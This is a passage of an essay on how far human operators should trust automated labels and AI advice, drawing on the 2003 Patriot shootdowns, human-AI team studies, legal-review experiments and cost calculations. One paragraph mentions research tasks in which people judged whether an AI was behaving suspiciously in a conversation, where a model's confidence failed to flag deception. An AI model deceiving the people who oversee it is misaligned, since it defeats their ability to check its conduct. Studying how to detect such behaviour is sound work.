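An operator can break the checking rule in two ways, by accepting a label that was worth checking or by checking one that wasn't. Simpson and Brander thought too much confidence might be worse than too little because its consequences are "potentially more harmful", but gave no further argument. The word "potentially" suggests they had the worst case in mind. But a mistake with a severe worst case can do less harm over a year than a small mistake that an operator makes every few minutes.

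### The case for the claim

When an operator accepts a wrong label, other people may act on it, sometimes with irreversible results, as when a ship fires on an airliner. If nothing dramatic follows, the operator may never find out that the label was wrong, and will trust the next one just as much. A needless check takes only a minute or two, and the operator notices the lost time. After a week of checks that found nothing, the operator has a good reason to do fewer. If all this is true, overconfidence can do much more harm than underconfidence and is less likely to correct itself.

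The worked example gives this argument some support. When a check costs 3 units, a needless one costs at most 4 on average: 3 for the check and 1 for the risk of overturning a right label. Skipping a check can cost as much as 77, because checking a wrong label saves 80 on average and costs 3. The worst skipped check is about 19 times as bad as the worst needless one. This ratio always equals the odds that a label is right when checking and not checking have the same average cost. In the example, this happens at a 5% chance of error, or odds of about 19 to 1.

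### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three crew members.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react fast and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

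The Patriot crew relied too much on the system, but their trust wasn't quite blind. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's answering equipment had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The Patriot crew could not try another type of query because nobody had loaded the codes for it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also knew little about what else was flying nearby. A more suspicious crew with the same equipment might have held fire, but would have had little evidence to justify it.

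Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the crews' trust to decisions others had made years earlier. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied the shootdowns at the request of the Army general in charge of air defence training, who was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training never covered this. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had taught them.

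The F/A-18 is a less clear example of overconfidence. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado incident, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the officer had either forgotten or not known that the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and the missile hit the F/A-18. The unit had a procedure for checking the system's output, but it failed because the officer misunderstood what the order would do.

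How unreasonable the crews' trust was depends on whether their errors are compared with the number of engagements or the number of coalition flights. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition flights at about 41,000, so the system led crews to shoot down roughly one flight in 20,000. The share of engagements that were mistakes was high mainly because Iraq fired so few missiles. If it had fired 900 instead of nine and Patriot had made the same two errors, that share would have been only 0.2%, and a policy of trusting the system would have looked much better. The Board similarly judged that a largely automatic system, with operators who trusted it, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

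The assessment should also include the nine missile engagements, of which the Board judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Nobody knows how many would have got through if the crews had been more suspicious.

The shootdowns support the premise that an error that operators accept can be irreversible. They fit less well with the idea that nobody notices such errors, since the Army investigated the shootdowns and then added similar incidents to its training. The less harmful errors fit that idea better. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army came out of that war more confident in Patriot's automatic mode.

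### When doubt is the more dangerous mistake

Whether overconfidence or underconfidence does more harm depends on what the program's label says as well as on how much the operator trusts it. If the program labels an incoming missile friendly, an operator who trusts the label does nothing, while one who doubts it may save the ship. If it labels the missile hostile, an operator who doubts it may lose the ship. The argument that overconfidence does more harm depends on the assumption that operators act when they trust a label and wait when they doubt it, which is often wrong.

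The harm from checking is also limited only if the operator can safely wait. The Patriot crew had a minute. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the label had been right, waiting could have killed the crew. In the 1991 war, a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to an official US report quoted by The Register (2004). A software fault caused the failure, rather than an operator's distrust, so the incident isn't an example of underconfidence. It does show how much harm a failure to fire can do, since nine times as many people died as in the two shootdowns of 2003.

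The response to the shootdowns created the conditions for a similar loss. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. An incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that. Patriot units did not fire again during the campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came to test the restriction. It might have been a sensible response to two shootdowns or a serious overcorrection. Any harm it could have caused stayed hidden, although hidden harm is supposed to be the problem with overconfidence.

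People can also react to a system they distrust by switching it off. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill while approaching the airport on Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. Guam's radar system could warn controllers when an aircraft was flying dangerously low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had disabled the warning over most of the area because it produced too many nuisance alerts. In its 2000 report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain*, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident mainly on the crew's handling of the approach, but found that disabling the warning had contributed.

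The FAA may have judged the system's accuracy correctly when it concluded that most of the alerts were false. Controllers who receive many false alerts can develop alert fatigue, so leaving the system unchanged also had a drawback. But by disabling the system, the FAA removed the useful warnings along with the false ones. A disabled system leaves no record of the warnings it would have given, so before the crash nobody working at Guam would have seen which useful warnings they were missing.

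### Distrust that lasts

An operator who ignores a system may remain underconfident in it, because they may never see it succeed and so may never have a reason to trust it again.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI programs. Each team could have two AI teammates, which could answer buzzer questions on their own. A wrong answer could lose points and shut the whole team out of that question. A team could mute an AI teammate, but it then stayed silent on buzzer questions for the rest of the game. After one AI confidently answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it.

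Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting AI teammates than they would have otherwise. The exception was a strong team that muted its AI teammates too readily. Compared with the best timing in hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average, in a game of twenty questions. The researchers conclude that over-reliance was more frequent but that under-reliance was more severe when it occurred.

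A team that muted its AI too early lost everything the AI would have contributed in the rest of the game, so it makes sense that these mistakes were severe. But the rules made muting permanent, so the study can't show whether teams would have changed their minds, though they did continue to see a muted AI's suggestions on other questions. The timing figures are also inconsistent. Gor and colleagues report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, but if only 18% of decisions were early, by 9.8 questions on average, those decisions could have moved the overall average by at most about 1.8 questions.

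### Counting both kinds of error

The tournaments also had questions that teams answered with their AI teammates. The players agreed on an answer, saw the two AI suggestions and then gave a final answer. Teams whose first answer was wrong failed to take a right one from the AI in 3.9% of 998 cases. Teams whose first answer was right switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of 666 cases. That is about 39 missed chances and 11 harmful switches. Every question was worth ten points, so teams lost about 390 points through under-reliance and 110 through over-reliance.

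These percentages do not mean that the players were especially stubborn, because in 604 of the 666 cases at least one AI agreed with the team's right answer, which made it easy to keep. In the other 62, where neither AI agreed, teams gave up their right answer 12.9% of the time. When neither AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and a right one was available, teams failed to adopt it only 2.0% of the time. Without support from their AI teammates, players were therefore more likely to abandon a right answer than to keep a wrong one.

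Under-reliance still did more harm because there were many more opportunities for it. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, while an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. As an AI improves, there are more right answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to accept, so an operator who is equally prone to both errors will under-rely more often.

The exact counts in Gor and colleagues' study should be read with some caution. It covered 1,440 answers, and the teams were initially wrong on about 820 of them, so it is unclear how they could have had 998 chances to take help. The players were also competing for points and small prizes, and nobody was hurt if they lost.

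In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues studied a task with more serious consequences. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can order them to pay without a hearing, but it should first check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. The researchers gave 66 law students real cases from Los Angeles. Some also saw AI recommendations supported by quotations from the case files.

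Students with the program were 6.0% (5.3 percentage points) more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a case that students without the program had judged correctly, but more often they followed a right one on a case that those students had got wrong.

The study's results for the seven legal requirements allow a rough comparison of the extremes:

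| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students without the program | 88.4% |
| The program alone | 92.7% |
| Students with the program | 93.7% |

A student who ignored the program's recommendations would have lost about five percentage points of accuracy, while one who accepted all of them would have lost about one. Judged by accuracy, too little confidence did more harm than too much. The one-point advantage over the program alone could easily be due to chance.

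Accuracy is a poor measure of harm here because it gives every error the same weight. If a reviewer overlooks a serious defect, someone may lose part of their wages over a debt that the creditor never proved, whereas a wrong objection to a valid claim may only make the creditor wait. Eleven of the reviewed cases had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. Students with the program caught nine of them, and students without it caught eight. Much of the gain in accuracy came from students objecting to fewer valid cases.

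The study also shows how overchecking one requirement can leave too little time for others. Students had ten minutes per case, and any requirement they had not finished checking counted as satisfied, so a student who spent too long on a needless check could end up accepting a real defect elsewhere in the file. The court's staff have only about four minutes per case. Of 92 sampled requests, the court had rejected none, although Worledge and colleagues found serious defects in six.

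### Where the two extremes cost the same

The total harm depends on both the number of mistakes and the harm each one does. In the worked example, 20 of the 100 labels deserve a check. Compared with the selective policy, constant checking adds 80 needless checks, and blind trust leaves out 20 useful ones.

| Extra cost compared with selective checking | If a check costs 3 | If a check costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
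| Each needless check | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| All 80 needless checks: constant checking | 190 | 590 |
| Each skipped check | 30 | 25 |
| All 20 skipped checks: blind trust | 600 | 500 |

At 8 units a check, skipping a useful check still does more than three times as much harm as making a needless one. But constant checking does more harm in total than blind trust, because an operator who checks everything makes four needless checks for every useful one that a blindly trusting operator skips.

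Blind trust costs 1,000 units whatever a check costs. Constant checking costs 290 + 100c units, where c is the cost of a check and the 290 comes from errors that the checks miss and correct labels that they overturn. The two policies cost the same when c is 7.1. Blind trust is worse if a check costs less than that, and constant checking is worse if it costs more. Working without the system costs 900 units, so at the break-even point an operator would do better to switch it off than to follow either policy.

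If acting on a wrong label causes a greater loss, the break-even point rises. With a loss of L for each error and the other numbers unchanged, it is:

break-even cost of a check = 0.08L − 0.9

If a mistake causes a loss of 200 units instead of 100, constant checking is better than blind trust as long as each check costs less than 15.1 units. If the loss is 1,000 units, that limit rises to 79.1. This is the strongest support for Simpson and Brander's claim, because a mistake on a warship can do far more harm than the loss of a minute of an operator's time.

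However, if wrongly overturning a right label also causes a loss of 1,000, the break-even point falls from 79.1 to 35. Delay can matter even more. Suppose that the loss from a wrong label is 100 again and a check takes 3 units of time, but each check also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of delaying the response to a missile, at a loss of 10,000. This risk adds 10 units to the average loss from a check, for a total of 13. Constant checking then leads to a loss of 1,590, much more than blind trust does.

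### A default for when the costs are unknown

Overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence in some settings but not all. It is worse where errors are serious and hard to reverse and the operator has time to check. Underconfidence can do at least as much harm where checks are slow, delay is dangerous or the system is so accurate that nearly every check is unnecessary.

The assumption that overconfidence does more harm is more useful as a default for an operator who doesn't yet know the costs. Suppose the loss from a wrong label is equally likely to be 50 or 1,000 units. The average loss is 525, so the break-even cost of a check is 41.1. If the loss is really 50, the break-even cost is only 3.1, and the operator may waste much time on checks. But the operator would risk far more by assuming that the loss is small. Uncertainty about the loss is therefore a reason to check more at first,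 if the operator is reasonably sure a delay won't be disastrous. If a delay might be disastrous, the same reasoning applies to the cost of the check and can favour accepting the label.

Checking also shows operators how often a new program is wrong, but underconfident operators don't always check. Those who reject every label unread, or turn the program off, learn as little about its error rate as those who accept every label.

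The default is most useful for decisions such as the Los Angeles court's, where a wrong judgment may cost someone their wages and a few more minutes of review will rarely hurt anyone. It would not have helped the Patriot crew, who had one minute to decide and could have caused deaths by either firing or waiting.

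## What helps an operator tell right hypotheses from wrong ones

Most of the naval operators thought they knew how accurate their system was but were unsure whether it was predictable. Knowing a system's accuracy helps an operator decide whether to use it, but the operator also has to know when the system is likely to fail in order to choose which labels to check.

Some kinds of help change how readily operators accept labels without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones. For example, an operator might accept 95% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones. If ten out of a hundred labels are wrong, she will accept six errors and reject four or five right labels. A warning about computer errors might cut her acceptance rates to 85% and 45%. She would then accept one or two fewer errors but reject nine more right labels. Better help would reduce the share of wrong labels she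 accepts without making her reject more right ones.

Experimenters who test such help therefore have to report separately how people do when the system is right and when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found mixed results in the experiments they reviewed. The methods that helped included second opinions and designs that make people think before accepting advice. Two common kinds of explanation had no effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. Each of these findings rests on one to three experiments. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were novices, so the results may not carry over to people who know their job as well as the naval operators did.

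### Explanations that expose an error

The naval system's explanations mainly served developers, but a trace of the rules also helps an operator when a rule is wrong. If the window reads "25 knots, therefore aircraft", anyone who has served on a fast ship will see the mistake. The trace is less useful when the rules are sound but the input is wrong. If the program has joined reports from two aircraft into one track, it may calculate a speed that neither aircraft reached. The trace will then show a high speed, a rule about high speeds and the label "hostile", with each step following from the one before.

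To catch this error, the operator has to see something that would look different if the label were wrong. The program could show the two sets of reports side by side, mark the gap between them and state that the label depends on joining them. The operator could then judge whether one aircraft could have crossed the gap in the time between the reports.

In an invented example, the program gets one label in ten wrong, and a rule trace looks convincing for 90% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones. A convincing trace then lowers the chance of error only from 10% to 9%. If the side-by-side display looks convincing for 90% of right labels but only 30% of wrong ones, the chance of error is under 4% when the display is convincing and 44% when it isn't. An operator who checked only the unconvincing cases would check 16 labels in every hundred, including seven of the ten wrong ones.

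Explanations can also make people accept more wrong answers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. An explanation may also fix someone's attention on the system's answer before they have thought of another. A program that gives a wrong answer will usually give reasons for it, and those reasons can be persuasive.

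Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, were more hopeful. They argued that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In one such experiment, people estimated a meal's calories from a photograph, and the explanation was a list of estimates for each ingredient. Checking the list required much the same estimating, so many people accepted the system's total.

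Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which people looked for the exit of a maze with suggestions from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong suggestions just as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where working alone took more effort, explanations reduced this over-reliance, and more so when they were easy to understand. People also over-relied less when a right answer earned them more money.

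These people seem to have weighed the effort of a check against its value, as they should under the checking rule. In the worked example of that rule, reducing the effort of a check from 8 units to 3 makes constant checking better than blind trust. An explanation that makes checks easier can therefore help even an operator who doesn't know which labels to check.

Effort can't fully explain overreliance, though. Skitka's students could check a directive at a glance, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. A route through a maze is also unusually easy to verify, because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall, while few hypotheses about a radar contact can be tested so decisively.

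### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested explanations on a more realistic task. Online recruits judged whether sentences written by Google's language model, Gemini, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers showed each group different parts of this work. Their main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

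| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| All of that, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| Two full AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

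The full account was the most helpful display when the AI was right and among the most harmful when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Quotations without a verdict were the only display Jain and colleagues tried that both helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

One reason may be that people who see no verdict have to reach one themselves. Another is that the quotations were sometimes better than the conclusion the AI drew from them. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, so the "wrong" column probably includes cases where the AI found good evidence but misjudged it. The quotations might have done more harm if the AI had found misleading evidence.

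The same approach on a ship would mean showing the operator a contact's height, its course and its failure to answer an identification query, without labelling it "hostile". That might work for a few doubtful contacts, but Jain's participants rated only about 14 sentences an hour, so an operator with forty contacts would need nearly three hours at that pace.

### Displays of uncertainty

A program that can estimate how likely each of its hypotheses is to be right could show the operator these estimates. They are meaningful only if they are calibrated, so that about 70% of the hypotheses marked as 70% certain are right. They also have to vary from case to case, or they will not help the operator choose which hypotheses to check.

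In Jain's experiments, a fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and defined its confidence as the share of usable answers that matched the most common one. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences but for only 60.5% of the 280 with a confidence of 62% or less. These figures imply that an operator who checked only those 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, would have covered almost half of the errors.

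People made poor use of the same confidence number when it appeared on their screens. Those who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, without any evidence, did significantly worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. The AI had low confidence on every sentence in this comparison, so the number displayed was itself a warning. People who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse than unaided people, but the results with and without the number were too close to show that adding it made things worse. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, showing the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure made no significant difference. The naval operators who asked for a graph of the system's certainty might therefore have gained less from it than they expected.

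Jain and colleagues got better results by keeping the AI's verdict on sentences where its confidence was above 62% and using a majority vote of several people for the rest. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people saw the search results and quotations. The method is a form of selective checking in which the program selects what people check. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave among the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller. A warship also rarely has several operators free to vote on one contact.

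The method works only if the system's confidence indicates whether it is right, and often it doesn't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), a study also led by Jain, tested the method on a wider range of questions, including science problems, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time. Sending its doubtful cases to people raised this only to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

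Part of the trouble was that the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the tasks that involved deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An operator who used such a score to choose which labels to check would do no better than by choosing at random.

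### Showing a second hypothesis

The naval system worked out several hypotheses but displayed only the best. Also showing the second-best could help the operator choose a useful check. If the two hypotheses were a fighter and an airliner, the operator might check the contact's height and whether it was following an air route.

Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions where the model was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

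Two suggestions helped people accept right answers but did little to help them reject wrong ones. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but that description is less accurate, because their participants did no worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Jain's participants, by contrast, did worse when they saw a full account and a verdict. Xu's participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

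The researchers also examined individual cases and found that suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify, for example by giving a reader of a long text one specific claim to look for. A nearly right suggestion also helped if it was easy to correct. On tedious questions, however, some participants used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut and never verified it. These observations fit the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues, but they come from reading examples rather than from a controlled experiment that varied the effort of verification.

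In another version, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by about 42 points on a set of hard science questions, though each figure rests on only a few questions. It made no difference on the deception tasks, where participants had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. GPT-5-mini's smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not the suspicious behaviour. A data-fusion program could fail in the same way if it prompted the operator to confirm a track's speed and height when the operator needed to determine whether the track combined two aircraft.

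### Judging before seeing the hypothesis

An operator who identifies a contact before seeing the system's label has an independent opinion to compare with it. Suppose there are two possible answers, the program is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 contacts in a hundred, including eight of the ten that the program gets wrong. The program is therefore wrong in 31% of disagreements but under 3% of agreements, so the operator can concentrate on checking the disagreements. Keeping his or her own answer every time they disagree would be a mistake, though, because the program is still right in 18 of the 26.

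Buçinca and colleagues tested this design along with two others meant to make people think. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise it, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. The researchers first analysed the three designs as one group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

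| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs clearly reduced over-reliance. On the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, people's accuracy rose by 19 points, although it was still much lower than that of people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because, judging by the averages, accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

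With these figures, the gain and the loss from such a design balance when the system is wrong about one time in five. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, the design would lower their accuracy, by between two and three points at one error in ten. This estimate is rough because the five-point loss is small and could easily be larger or smaller in another group.

Asking operators to judge first also takes time. At 90 seconds per contact, an operator would spend two and a half hours on a hundred contacts, as long as without the system. Asking for a first judgement on only the twenty most doubtful would take half an hour, but the program would have to identify them. Participants in Buçinca's experiment also found these designs more complex than one that showed the suggestion at once. A busy operator could easily start entering arbitrary answers just to see the label.

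Answering first doesn't completely protect people from wrong advice, even when they take their first answer seriously. The physicians in Chanda's study answered each question alone before they saw the program's answer, and they still changed 17 right answers to wrong ones. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants also give a first answer, so that researchers can measure reliance. If judging first reduces over-reliance, those experiments may understate how often people follow wrong advice when a system shows its answer immediately.

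### Training that includes failures

The US Army never taught its Patriot operators that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have studied what happens when trainees do encounter such failures. They had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

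In a 2006 experiment by this group, participants who received wrong diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that the aid could fail. However, they did not look at the gauges more often when the aid was silent. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested missed alarms. During training, the aid raised no alarm for two of ten faults for half of the 23 participants. The other half were only warned that the aid could fail.

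| In the test that followed | Warned only | Met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of the gauges per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The training helped participants only with the kind of failure they had met. They watched the gauges more while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully and followed the wrong one just as often. Similarly, an operator trained only on mislabelled tracks might remain poor at noticing tracks that the program had failed to form.

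The group that had only been warned caught up with the trained group after a single missed fault. Training therefore seems to have taken the place of one bad experience with the system, but it is still worthwhile if that first failure could sink a ship. All these percentages are uncertain because there were so few participants.

Seeing a wrong diagnosis had a clearer effect in a larger experiment. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students use the same kind of aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of the students had already seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen no failure.

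The early failure changed checking much less. Over the longer sessions, participants who had seen it looked at 97.4% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, and the others looked at 92.0%. This five-point gap seems too small to explain the whole difference in errors. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seem to have taken in little of it. The early failure may have made people read the gauges more attentively as well as open more of them.

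These experiments measured checking and errors but not how often participants rejected a right diagnosis, so the training may simply have made people warier. They also don't show that it taught anyone when to check. Participants who looked at 97% of the relevant information for every diagnosis were close to constant checking, and they had time for it because the aid produced only about one diagnosis every six minutes.

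To teach selective checking, instructors would probably have to show trainees failures with a recognisable cause, such as a fast ship or two aircraft flying close together. Trainees can't learn what to watch for from failures that follow no pattern. None of the Berlin experiments compared the two kinds of failure.

Practice at the task can also help people find errors, because they learn more about what a right answer looks like. Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of fact-checkers after many had gained experience. Unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of this could be because weaker raters had left. On the doubtful sentences, displaying search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy. A designer who tests a display only on new operators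 may therefore choose one that makes them less accurate a few months later.
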